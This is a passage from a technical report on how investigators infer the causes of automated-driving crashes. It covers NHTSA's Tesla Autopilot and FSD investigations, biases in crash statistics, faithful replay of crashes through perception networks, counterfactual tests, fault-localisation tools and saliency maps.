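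The evidence about training is thin and somewhat inconsistent. Cummings cited a statement, which the court attributes to the owner's manual, that Tesla would label only barriers on or near freeways and highways for the vision system to recognise. Bloom accepted her conclusion that this left Autopilot effectively blind to obstacles on roads like this one. But the car did detect the Tahoe and the end of the road. The missing labels might still have affected how the network responded to the row of road signs between the car and the Tahoe, but the court's order describes no test of this.

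## Inference from many crashes: the US regulator's Tesla investigations

The Key Largo data came from a single car, whereas NHTSA has compared hundreds of Tesla crashes to find out what they have in common. If it finds a safety defect, it can press for a recall without having to show which part of a neural network failed. One of these investigations led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023. Another, into crashes in glare, fog and dust, was still open in October 2026.

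### 956 crashes in eight categories

The first investigation began in August 2021 with 11 crashes at emergency scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). NHTSA later upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the more thorough stage of a defect investigation, and numbered it EA22002. By the end of August 2023 the agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) divides them like this:

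| Category | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Loss of grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Indeterminate | 131 | 4 |
| Driver apparently switched off Autosteer without meaning to | 111 | 0 |
| Autopilot not fully engaged, or unrelated to the crash | 81 | 7 |
| FSD Beta, a separate Tesla system, in use | 75 | 1 |
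| Other | 37 | 0 |

Frontal impacts were 22% of the crashes but 13 of the 29 fatal ones. The evidence behind the table is uneven because NHTSA studied onboard video, EDR data and vehicle logs in depth for 446 crashes, but relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts for the other 510, with video and logs for only some. It set aside 131 crashes as indeterminate, about the same share of each group (15% and 13%).

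The frontal category groups crashes by what the car hit, regardless of what its network did. NHTSA describes these as situations beyond Autopilot's capabilities, and gives both "obstacle detection" and "forward path planning" as examples. A crash into a stopped truck would therefore fall into the same category whether the car never detected the truck or detected it but planned a path through it.

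### Five seconds in plain view

NHTSA then asked how long an attentive driver would have had to react. For 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the detailed group, it had enough data to measure the time from when the hazard would have come into view until impact. That time was at least 10 seconds in 19 crashes, 5 to 10 seconds in 40, 2 to 5 seconds in 42, and less than 2 seconds in 8. So the hazard was visible for five seconds or more in 59 of the 109 crashes (54%). Because the other 34 crashes lacked enough data, the share for all 143 could be anywhere between 41% and 65%.

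Five seconds of warning is usually enough for a driver to stop before reaching a hazard. At 65 mph a car covers about 477 feet in that time, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 320 feet to stop. But in 135 incidents where NHTSA could reconstruct the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered equally late or not at all. This is good evidence that the drivers were not paying attention. NHTSA could get these figures from video, pedal and steering data, without the neural network's confidence scores.

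These findings explain much less about the software. If a car hit a truck that had been in view for six seconds, the network may have given the truck a low score, the tracker may have dropped it, or a braking rule may have ignored it. Too little time was a reasonable explanation at Culver City, where the fire engine was uncovered for about three seconds, but it is harder to accept when the hazard was in view for ten. Even so, a person may recognise a hazard before the camera image contains much detail for the network to use. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, for example, a car 1.8 metres wide is only about 12 pixels across at 477 feet.

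NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier because it combined a permissive Autopilot with a weak system for keeping drivers engaged. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but filed a recall covering 2,031,220 vehicles. The software update made alerts more prominent, simplified how drivers switch Autosteer on and off, added checks, and allowed Tesla to suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. These changes were all aimed at the driver, so an updated car could still fail to detect a fire engine it would have missed before the update. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, citing crashes of updated cars and its own tests.

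### Nine crashes in poor visibility

The newer investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that also steers on city streets but is still Level 2. FSD relies only on cameras. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras' view has become poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By 18 March 2026, when it closed that evaluation and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, it had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. According to NHTSA's opening summary,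 the engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and adds six recent incidents for study.

NHTSA found additional crashes in the material Tesla sent it, and writes that in each of these FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". The agency does not say how many there were or whether any are among the nine. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the fatal crash killed a pedestrian, so the finding about lead vehicles can't be extended to all nine.

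The phrase also covers two different failures. If the car lost track of the vehicle ahead, the network had detected it earlier, and investigators would want to know what changed in the image or why the tracker dropped it. If the car never detected the vehicle, the image may have contained no usable outline, or the network may have failed to recognise one that was there.

The software could have missed the vehicle, the poor visibility, or both, and the alleged defect is the failure to detect poor visibility. A perfect degradation detector would have warned the driver without improving the network's perception of the road, while a better perception network might have detected the vehicle through the glare even if the detector gave no warning.

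Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. The labels seem to be those on crash records, not training images. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting over part of the period, so there may well have been more than nine crashes.

### What kind of evidence "3 of 9" is

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it.

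This claim is counterfactual, so it goes further than anything in the crash counts. Its strength depends on how Tesla reached it. If Tesla ran the recorded images through the old and new software and found earlier alerts in three cases, that would be fairly strong evidence that the detector mattered in those three. If an engineer read the crash descriptions and judged where the update would have helped, the claim would be an informed opinion. NHTSA does not specify the method. "Affected" is also vague, because an alert half a second earlier would count even if it came too late for the driver to react. In the other six crashes, the update might have made no difference, or there may have been too little data to tell.

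Even a well-tested result would not identify what blinded the cameras, because an update that lowers the threshold for an alert could help in fog, dust and glare alike. The dates suggest, but do not establish, that Tesla's engineers used the fatal crash to develop the update. If they did, success on that crash would be weaker evidence than success on one they had never studied. With only nine crashes, the true share that the update affects could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%, even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, which they are not.

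Tesla is best placed to check the figure, because it holds the software versions and whatever recordings survive. NHTSA can demand these records. In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, it asked for video of each crash with and without annotations, the planned path, and Tesla's assessment of whether "direct photon counting" would have improved detection, with an explanation if Tesla could not tell. Tesla had said in April 2025 that this technique eliminates the degradation caused by glare. That could be true where image processing discards contrast that the sensor captured, but not where the light has saturated the sensor itself.

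In the letter, NHTSA came closer to asking about training than any of the crash investigations did. It requested the size of the datasets, the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust, ten randomly chosen examples of each condition that triggers an alert, the thresholds, and counts of misses and false alarms. But these requests concerned two versions of the "vision failsafe", which is supposed to detect poor visibility. Full answers could show why the failsafe gave no alert without explaining why the perception network missed the vehicle ahead. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla's changes to reduce false braking had affected the number of misses.

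Tesla had to reply by 12 August 2026 and could ask NHTSA to keep parts of the reply confidential. According to Jalopnik, an engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall. A timeline that Digital Trends published after a crash on 13 October shows no recall from this investigation.

### The Wall Street Journal's 222 crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes involving driver assistance, but the public versions of Tesla's reports leave out most of the details. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal tried to fill them in by matching Tesla's federal reports with crash reports from individual states. According to the Journal's video, reporters pieced together 222 of more than 1,000 crashes. In 44, a Tesla on Autopilot veered suddenly, and in 31 it failed to stop or yield for an obstacle. The failures to stop accounted for the most serious injuries and deaths.

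Like NHTSA's categories, these counts describe what cars did. The Journal had perception data for far fewer crashes. Notebookcheck reports that the Journal obtained computers from salvaged Teslas and sent them to hackers, who extracted the data.

One case in the video is the death of Steven Hendrickson, whose Model 3 hit an overturned truck in Fontana, California, at about 2:30 a.m. on 5 May 2021. The truck had been lying there for five minutes, according to KABC's *Fatal Tesla crash on 210 Freeway near Fontana prompts investigation* (2021). The highway patrol first said that Autopilot was engaged, but a day later said that this had yet to be confirmed, according to InsideEVs' *CHP Said Autopilot Was Engaged In Fatal Tesla Crash, Denied It Later*. The Journal later obtained video and partial data and showed them to experts, one of whom said that the system had not been trained on pictures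 of an overturned double trailer and did not recognise it.

This hypothesis is sensible and resembles NHTSA's remark about vehicle rears after Williston. But it is an interpretation, since the video shows neither the training set nor a score for the truck. Tesla said that the car had warned Hendrickson 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and had begun braking before impact. If the car did brake, something in the system reacted, though perhaps far too late, and it is less likely that the system completely failed to recognise the truck as an obstacle.

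An anonymous hacker gave the Journal better data for a similar crash near Los Angeles in 2021. The narrator says that when a crashed pickup came into view, one of the Tesla's cameras saw it and another did not. As the car got closer, it failed to recognise the pickup and hit it at full speed. As with the pedestrians in the Key Largo video, "saw" could mean that the pickup was visible in the camera's image or that the system detected it.

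In the video, John Bernal, a former Tesla data labeller, says he noticed while labelling clips that poorly calibrated cameras could place the same truck in positions several feet apart. Software that compares the cameras' views might then fail to combine them. The video gives no calibration figures for the car that crashed, so poor calibration remains a possible cause, which someone with the data could test.

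### Glare and the missing denominator

Comparing crashes can reveal things that a single log cannot. If cars of different ages keep hitting things in low sun on different roads, an unusual fault in one car is no longer a good explanation. Glare can ruin an image through a known mechanism, so even a modest pattern deserves attention.

But a share of crashes is not a measure of risk. Suppose that 40 of 100 crashes into stopped vehicles happened in glare. To find out how much glare raises the risk per stopped vehicle encountered, investigators also need to know how often cars meet stopped vehicles in glare and get past safely:

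$$\frac{P(\text{crash}\mid\text{glare})}{P(\text{crash}\mid\text{no glare})}=\frac{P(\text{glare}\mid\text{crash})}{P(\text{no glare}\mid\text{crash})}\times\frac{P(\text{no glare})}{P(\text{glare})}$$

Suppose 40% of crashes happen in glare. If only 5% of all encounters happen in glare, the crash risk is nearly 13 times as high in glare as outside it, but if 40% do, the risk is the same. NHTSA's nine incidents cannot be used to estimate even the share of crashes that happen in glare, because the agency selected them for poor visibility.

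Tesla reports its crash rates by miles driven. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives the company's figures as roughly 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, against about 2.1 million for Teslas that people drive themselves with active safety features on. These figures are evidence about overall safety, although the two groups may drive on different roads. They don't show how many parked fire engines the cars encountered in low sun, or how many they handled correctly.

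The crashes that reach investigators are also a biased sample. Tesla learns of a crash mostly when airbags or similar devices fire, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police report. A broken antenna or missing mobile signal can also prevent the car from reporting a crash. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that the cars had never reported to Tesla. It said that for such reasons it did not rely on a simple comparison of manufacturers' crash rates, and also looked at the circumstances of the crashes.

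Redaction makes it harder for outsiders to find patterns. In October 2025, a 2020 Model 3 stopped on a highway in Florida and another stopped on a highway in Arizona. Other vehicles ran into them, and one person died in each crash. OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026) says that Tesla reported a speed of 0 mph and driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" in both cases but withheld the narrative and software version. The cars may have braked for something that wasn't there, or the drivers may have become ill or fallen asleep. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* matches such reports to news stories, which can identify the place and the victims but not what the car detected.

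According to Playtech's *236 de accidente raportate într-o singură lună pentru sistemele Tesla de asistență* (2026), Tesla's monthly crash reports rose from 135 in March 2026 to 236 in July, but interpreting the increase would require data on mileage, fleet size, road types and software versions.

Software changes make it especially hard to infer perception failures from many crashes, because a crash pattern can continue after the network that produced it has been replaced. EA22002 pooled crashes from 2018 to 2023, while Tesla moved from cameras with radar to cameras alone. NHTSA found late or absent driver reactions across all hardware versions, which strengthens its conclusion about drivers, but the perception failures behind the crashes may have changed several times.

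Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 in November 2026. The company claimed a 25-fold improvement in a measure of critical interventions but did not disclose the underlying data, according to UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15*. The nine crashes cannot show whether this version has the same weakness in glare.

### Acting without knowing the cause

NHTSA's defence of its first investigation would be that it didn't need a network-level cause. A crash of this kind requires two failures:

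$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{system misses hazard}) \times P(\text{driver fails to step in}\mid\text{miss})$$

Suppose a system misses one hazard in 1,000 and drivers catch 95% of the misses. The car then crashes at one hazard in 20,000. If better driver monitoring raises the proportion caught to 99%, the car crashes at one hazard in 100,000 with the same network. The improvement would be the same whether the misses came from glare, a high threshold or a tracking rule. Waiting for a full explanation would have left cars on the road with a known problem, and Tesla might have replaced the network before anyone found the explanation.

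I see no good objection to this argument for the 2023 recall, but the argument depends on the remedy changing what drivers do.

 

NHTSA's inquiry into the remedy is still a check on that. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through the cones and flares of a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Its driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, which would make the second factor in the equation 1, though they had not confirmed that FSD was active.

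It is also 1 in a car that has no driver. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. They have no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opened an audit of how Tesla certified them under federal safety standards. A louder alert or a stricter attention monitor would not help in such a car. In the example above, its crash rate would be the network's miss rate of one in 1,000, unless another sensor or a separate safety system caught some of the misses. A degradation detector could still help, but only if the car then slowed down or stopped safely on its own.

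A regulator can still act against driverless cars without examining their neural networks. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders, including cars that drove into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares and cones. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes a bill that followed, which includes emergency hotlines, enforceable performance standards and geofencing (electronic limits on where a car may go). Geofencing can keep cars away from a fire even if nobody knows why they fail to recognise one.

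The harder decision is when to lift such a restriction. Testing can partly replace an explanation. If a car passes $n$ independent, representative trials without a miss, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

so 3,000 clean approaches to emergency scenes in glare would support a rate below one in 1,000. The result holds only for the conditions and the software version in the trials. After an update, the developer would have to repeat them or show that the change could not have affected how the network responds to those scenes, and for that it would need to know something about how the network works.

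## Replaying a crash through the network

Replaying a crash can recover scores and dropped candidates that the car never logged, which a counterfactual test can then compare. None of the investigations described so far published such a test of a perception network. Uber came closest after the Tempe crash, but it changed several parts of its software at once.

### What a faithful replay needs

A faithful replay starts from the images as they left the sensor. A sensor may distinguish 4,096 levels of brightness, while ordinary video keeps 256. Under a simple linear conversion, 16 sensor levels become one video level, so a trailer 10 levels darker than the sky can come out the same shade. Compression removes more detail, usually starting with faint differences that viewers hardly notice. A network might therefore miss a pale trailer in the stored video that it detected on the road. Heavy compression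 also adds blocky edges, which can lead the network to detect a trailer in the video that it missed on the road.

A replay needs footage from every camera the network used. For the Delray Beach crash, Tesla supplied video from the forward-facing camera but only stills from the full set of eight. If that network combined the views, running it on the forward video alone would give it an input it never received in the car. Engineers also need the calibration, which is each camera's exact position and angle. An error of half a degree in the angle shifts the estimated position of an object 100 metres away by almost 90 centimetres, which may be enough to stop the software from matching the object with a radar echo.

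A replay must use the same versions of the weights, thresholds and other software that ran in the car during the crash. An over-the-air update replaces them, so a later test on the same car shows only whether the new software would have detected the trailer. Comparing versions is also useful, for example to check Tesla's three-of-nine estimate, but the manufacturer has to keep a working copy of the old version.

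Memory is easy to overlook. Suppose a network combines each new set of images $x_t$ with its memory $m_{t-1}$ of earlier ones:

$$m_t = g(m_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The first few replayed outputs then depend on a memory that the recording may not contain. Engineers can save that memory, or start the replay early enough that the initial memory has little effect on the outputs they need. For example, if each step keeps 90% of the old memory, only about 4% remains after 30 images, or one second at 30 images a second. A track can last much longer than that, so a five-second snapshot like the one from Key Largo may not be enough.

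Even with all of this, the same inputs can produce different behaviour. Many robots and some automated vehicles use Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), which passes messages between programs that run at the same time. Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues explain in *One Behavior, Out of Order* (2026) that the result can depend on how the computer schedules those programs, which makes faults hard to reproduce. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) describes earlier work that found events happening out of order in Autoware.Auto, an open-source driving system, and warned of misaligned data. A car at 70 mph covers about a metre between one image and the next, so pairing an image with the wrong radar reading could prevent a match.

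*RSLCPP* (Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to get identical results from ROS 2 simulations on different processors. This makes a test repeatable, but it doesn't recover the order in which messages arrived before a crash. Unless the car recorded that order, every replay may use the same wrong one.

Hardware matters because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports tests of a language model on seven types of graphics chip. Repeated runs on the same type matched to the last bit, but runs on chips with different architectures did not. It is therefore safest to replay the crash on the same type of chip as the car's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests consistent integer arithmetic as the simplest remedy, but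 an investigator cannot switch to it after the crash if the car's network used another kind of arithmetic.

If the hardware doesn't match, engineers need to know how large the numerical differences are. A difference of 0.001 doesn't matter for a trailer that scored 0.31 against a threshold of 0.5, but it could change the result for one that scored 0.4995. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes the same point about medical images, where numerical differences are harmless unless they change the model's top answer.

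A good way to check whether a replay is faithful is to compare its output with everything the car logged during the approach, including other vehicles and lane lines. This is better than checking only for the miss, which does not prove the replay is faithful because a blank image would reproduce it too. Comparing raw scores would make the check much stricter. *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021) points out that small differences between computers show up in these scores but tend to disappear once the software reduces them to a label.

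### Changing one thing at a time

Once a replay reproduces the crash, engineers can run a counterfactual test:

1. Run the original recording and note the object's score in each image, including scores below the threshold.
2. Change one factor and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the same software on the changed recording.
4. Compare the scores image by image, then check whether the tracker, the fusion step and the brakes respond differently.
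5. Repeat with other factors, and with a change that should make no difference.

Suppose a car misses a pale trailer against a bright sky. Its threshold is 0.5, and its tracker wants three detections in a row. Engineers replay three consecutive images and get these invented scores:

| Change | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Track? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.34 | No |
| Trailer painted dark | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Yes |
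| Sky darkened | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Trailer lowered by 50 cm | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.53 | No |
| Roadside grass darkened | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.33 | No |
| Trailer painted dark and sky darkened | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.37 | No |

Lowering the trailer puts more of its side in front of dark trees on the horizon, which raises the score. Over the three images, this produces only one detection, in the third, which isn't enough for a track. Engineers who tested only that image would conclude that lowering the trailer restores detection. Darkening the grass serves as a control. If it had also raised the score, the network would probably have been reacting to the editing rather than the trailer.

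### When two changes each restore detection

In the example, the car detects the trailer if either the trailer or the sky is darker. Both the pale paint and the bright sky were necessary for the miss, so calling either one the cause would be misleading.

The row with both changes shows how they are related. If the two worked independently, their effects on the raw value $z$ behind the score would roughly add up. In the second image, $z$ starts at −0.80, the dark paint adds 2.07 and the darker sky adds 1.46:

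$$z = -0.80 + 2.07 + 1.46 = 2.73$$

That would be a score of 0.94, but the actual score is 0.35, because a dark trailer against a dark sky is about as hard to pick out as a pale trailer against a bright one. The cause is therefore best described as low contrast between the trailer and its background. An engineer who blamed white paint might collect thousands of pictures of white trailers and still leave the car unable to detect a dark one at dusk.

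Testing one change at a time can also make a real cause look harmless. Suppose the camera misses the trailer, the radar software discards the trailer's echo as that of a road sign, and the fusion rule requires both sensors to agree before the car brakes. Fixing only the camera or only the radar doesn't make the car brake, so engineers who checked only for braking would wrongly conclude that neither fault contributed to the crash. They also have to test changes in pairs, and even ten factors make 45 pairs.

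The same method can test individual stages of the software. Engineers can feed a perfect detection of the trailer to the stages after the network and see whether the car brakes. If the Delray Beach car's automatic emergency braking was designed not to brake for crossing traffic, as Tesla said, it should not have braked even with a perfect detection. This test could have confirmed that without any camera images.

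In a simulated accident described in *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024), an open-source driving system called LAV stopped abruptly in a roundabout with a red truck ahead. One of its networks estimated the probability that the car should brake at about 0.2, and the software braked at anything above 0.1. Feng and colleagues attribute the estimate to the truck's partial resemblance to a red traffic light. Removing the truck prevented the stop, and so did raising the threshold, but raising the car's maximum speed did not.

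Feng and colleagues call the truck the "triggering entity" and the threshold the "misconfiguration". This distinction is sensible because the truck is part of the scene, while the threshold is something the developer can change. But the resemblance to a traffic light is their interpretation, since neither change shows what in the truck the network was responding to.

The paper's tool, also called ROCAS, automates the search. It rebuilds the accident in a simulator from recorded positions and changes the surroundings until the accident no longer happens. It compares the messages from the two runs to find the module where they first diverge in a way that could explain the accident. It then searches that module's settings for a small change that also prevents the accident. Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, has more than 1,100 settings, and narrowing the search to one module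 cut the number of settings to try by about 86% on average. Without this step, the search found nothing in 12 hours.

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents, which they grouped into 12 types. For 10 of the types, it found a setting that was responsible. The other two types came from missing features, such as the ability to avoid a vehicle approaching from the side or behind.

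A change that prevents one accident can still be a bad repair. In another type of accident, LAV stopped for the wrong traffic light, and ROCAS prevented this by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. A car with that setting might also drive through real red lights. Feng and colleagues found that their changed settings did better than the originals in 200 further runs, but these runs were slight variations on the same accidents.

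### Explaining a crash without rerunning it

Other tools look for causes in the recording alone. In *ACAV*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) built one for Apollo 7.0. They ran Apollo in the SVL simulator for two days, producing 1,260 test drives and 131 accidents. They kept 110 accidents, leaving out those in which the car had already stopped at its destination or another vehicle hit it from behind.

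The tool, ACAV, first shortens the recording. It divides the recording into 0.08-second frames and describes each frame by the road layout, the nearby road users and the car's current plan. When these descriptions change, ACAV uses a weighted vote to decide whether to start a new segment, with a change of plan counting double. It then drops segments in which most frames have no junction, crossing, stop sign or relevant road user nearby.

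This removed 62% of the frames but kept 94% of those that mattered for safety. In one case, it cut a recording from 17 seconds to 4. But keeping only the last four seconds of every recording would have lost 28% of the important frames. Very short logs, such as the two seconds before impact that the Mach-E's BlueCruise module kept, may therefore miss important frames too.

In its second stage, ACAV compares what the car planned with what happened next. It draws a graph of distance against time, with the car's plan as a curve and each other road user as a block that occupies part of the car's path for a while. It draws each block twice, once from the car's prediction and once from where the road user went later in the recording. It then looks for five kinds of causal event in order:

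- The software had decided that it could ignore the other road user.
- The planned curve avoids the predicted block but crosses the real one, so the software predicted the wrong path.
- The predictions were right, but the car made a bad decision, such as overtaking at a junction.
- The decision was reasonable, but the planned speed was unsafe.
- The plan was safe, but the car didn't follow it, for example because it skidded.

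ACAV found at least one such event in 103 of the 110 accidents (94%). The other seven were light scrapes. It reported unsafe speed planning 67 times, a wrong predicted path 51 times, a road user wrongly ignored 26 times and a bad decision 17 times. Loss of control appeared in all 103 because every accident took place in simulated rain or snow, so it is of little use in telling the accidents apart.

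To test whether ACAV could identify the event that caused an accident, Sun and colleagues planted eight different faults in Apollo and collected 1,206 more simulated accidents. ACAV identified the planted fault as the main cause in 1,064 of them (88%). It did better with faults in prediction (96%) than in planning (86%), where one fault often set off several related events.

None of the five events is a perception error. If the software never detected a trailer, the recording may contain no path for ACAV to compare with the plan. ACAV also doesn't rerun the software with changes, so it can show that a wrong prediction preceded a crash, but not that a correct one would have prevented it.

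Newer tools trace failures further into the code. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HINT, which uses large language models to identify the module most likely to have failed, then compares that module's design documents with its source code and ranks the parts that don't match. On nine real Apollo bugs reproduced in simulation, HINT identified the right module for eight. It ranked the faulty class (a unit of code) among its top five candidates for seven bugs, but first for only two.

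HINT was tested only on bugs in prediction, planning or control. It would be hard to extend to a perception network, because it compares what code does with what the code was meant to do, and a network's weights have no stated purpose.

Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, studied 12 past incidents involving the software of Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Their system of several AI agents named the faulty file among its top three explanations in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent. Of the two experts who judged the explanations, one accepted at least one of the top three in 9 cases and the other in only 4. In 3 cases, the system found the right file but neither expert accepted its explanation.

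Seegers and colleagues also hid the incident reporter's theory from all but one of the agents, because a single agent in their early trials tended to fixate on it. Human investigators run a similar risk when the manufacturer supplies the first explanation of a crash, as Tesla did after Williston.

### Finding the module that failed

Antonante and colleagues try to identify a failing module by checking whether the outputs of different modules agree. They treat each module as a black box, so the method works on both neural networks and hand-written code. One version chooses the smallest set of faults that explains the disagreements, which assumes that faults are rare and don't usually coincide. Suppose the lidar detects a trailer, the sun dazzles the camera and the radar software discards the echo. The camera and radar outputs both show a clear road, so the smallest explanation is a faulty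 lidar, even though only the lidar was correct.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) make a stronger assumption in *MoDitector*. Their tool searches a simulator for failures in which one module errs and all the others work correctly throughout. They chose this definition because it is hard to name a root cause when several modules err. The tool generated about 217 such failures, including 55 in which the perception module was at fault.

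Their own data suggest that failures often don't meet the one-module definition. They ran two earlier test generators on the same driving system, and 47 of the 98 failures from one and 190 of the 265 from the other did not meet it. A simulator also has the true position of every object, which makes perception errors easy to spot. After a real crash, someone has to work out those positions from whatever the sensors recorded.

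### Limits of an altered replay

An edited image may be unlike anything the network was trained on. If engineers paint a trailer dark but leave a sharp outline around it, the score may rise because of the outline. Darkening the trailer in small steps helps to catch this. If the score jumps at the first slight change and then stays flat, the editing is probably responsible. Image generators can make more natural pictures, but according to *CoLa-DCE* (2024), it is often unclear which features they have changed. Methods that examine the network's internal activations avoid editing but have other problems. A better check is to photograph real trailers of two colours under the same sky and run the original software on the photographs.

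Simulated sensors create a similar difficulty, since a rendered sun may not scatter light inside the lens as the real one does. Feng and colleagues argue that good simulators now closely reflect real conditions. They also had little choice but to use simulation, because companies rarely release data from real crashes. Their simulations are reasonable for testing a braking rule, but much less suitable for explaining why a network missed a trailer that differed from the sky by a few levels of brightness. If the original images survive, engineers can check the simulator by rendering the crash scene unchanged. If the network scores the trailer 0.31 in the real images and 0.70 in the rendered ones, the simulator has left out something that affected the score.

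A recording also becomes less useful once the car behaves differently. If a change makes the car brake at 7 m/s², it will be 3.5 metres behind its recorded position after one second and 14 metres behind after two, but the recorded images will still show the view from the original positions. The replay can show that the car would have begun to brake, but a separate calculation or a simulation is needed to find out whether it would have stopped in time.

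The calculation also needs an assumption about how other road users would react. A truck driver who hasn't noticed the car will probably carry on as before, but a pedestrian may step back when the car slows, and a driver behind may fail to stop. ROCAS requires the changed run to match the original until shortly before the accident. Otherwise, keeping the car parked would count as preventing any crash. The rule doesn't ensure that other road users respond realistically once the runs differ.

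Replaying a crash gives less precise answers when the car uses an end-to-end driving network. Feng and colleagues say that ROCAS could still identify the object that triggered the accident, but not a faulty module or setting. The network may also have no trailer score to compare, so engineers would have to compare the planned path before and after each change.

All of these tests keep the network's weights fixed, so they can't show why training left it sensitive to low contrast. To test whether the training pictures included too few trailers seen from the side, the manufacturer would have to add more of them, retrain the network and replay the crash. It would also have to train several networks with the extra pictures and several without, because training usually involves random choices, and two networks trained on the same pictures can give the same trailer different scores.

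## Looking inside the network: heat maps, internal activations and written reasoning

Engineers who have the original images and the network's weights can replay a missed detection as often as they like. But a counterfactual test only checks a change that somebody has thought of trying, and nobody may have thought of the real cause. Researchers have developed several methods to search for possible causes in the network itself. Some mark the pixels that most affect a score, and others examine the values that pass between layers. Some newer driving models also generate written reasons for their actions.

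### What a heat map measures

A saliency map, or heat map, colours each pixel of an image according to how much it affects one of the network's outputs. The simplest kind uses the gradient:

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $S$ is the score to explain. For each pixel, $E$ gives the rate at which the score changes as the pixel becomes slightly brighter. If a pixel on a trailer's upper edge has a value of −0.002, making it one level brighter lowers the score by about 0.002.

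The gradient describes only tiny changes. In the invented example of the pale trailer, dark paint raised the score from 0.31 to 0.78, but the gradient at the original image need not predict such a jump. The map also fades when the network misses an object badly. For the confidence score $p$ and the raw value $z$ behind it, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}$$

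The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.21 for a trailer that scored 0.31, but only 0.0025 for one with a raw value of −6. Engineers can avoid this problem by computing the heat map from the raw value $z$ instead.

### Choosing a target for a missed object

A heat map explains a network's output, but when the network misses a truck, there is no detection to explain. Investigators therefore have to choose a target by drawing a box around the truck and labeling it "truck". They then look for the pixels that raise or lower the network's support for that answer.

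Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, built a method called D-RISE that does this without access to the weights. It covers random parts of the image, usually 5,000 times with about half the image hidden each time, and runs the detector on every version. For version $i$, it compares each candidate $j$ with the target and keeps the best match:

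$$w_i = \max_j \left(\text{box overlap}_j \times \text{class similarity}_j \times \text{objectness}_j\right)$$

Objectness is the detector's score for the box containing an object of any kind, and D-RISE omits it for detectors that don't produce one. The map is the sum of the masks $M_i$, each multiplied by its weight:

$$H = \sum_i w_i M_i$$

Areas that tend to be visible when the match is good come out bright.

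In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' images, the detector missed a backpack, but the heat map still highlighted its straps. They suggest that when a map highlights parts of a missed object, the failure probably happened in later processing, for example when the software removed duplicate boxes. When the map highlights nothing relevant, the network may never have learned the necessary features.

This rule is too simple. *DExT* (2022), which describes a toolkit for explaining detectors, gives an example of a motorcycle that the detector missed even though its fuel tank and right throttle stand out clearly on the heat map. The motorcycle scored 0.13 against a threshold of 0.5, so the low score was enough for the detector to discard it before removing any duplicates. The map doesn't show why the score was so low.

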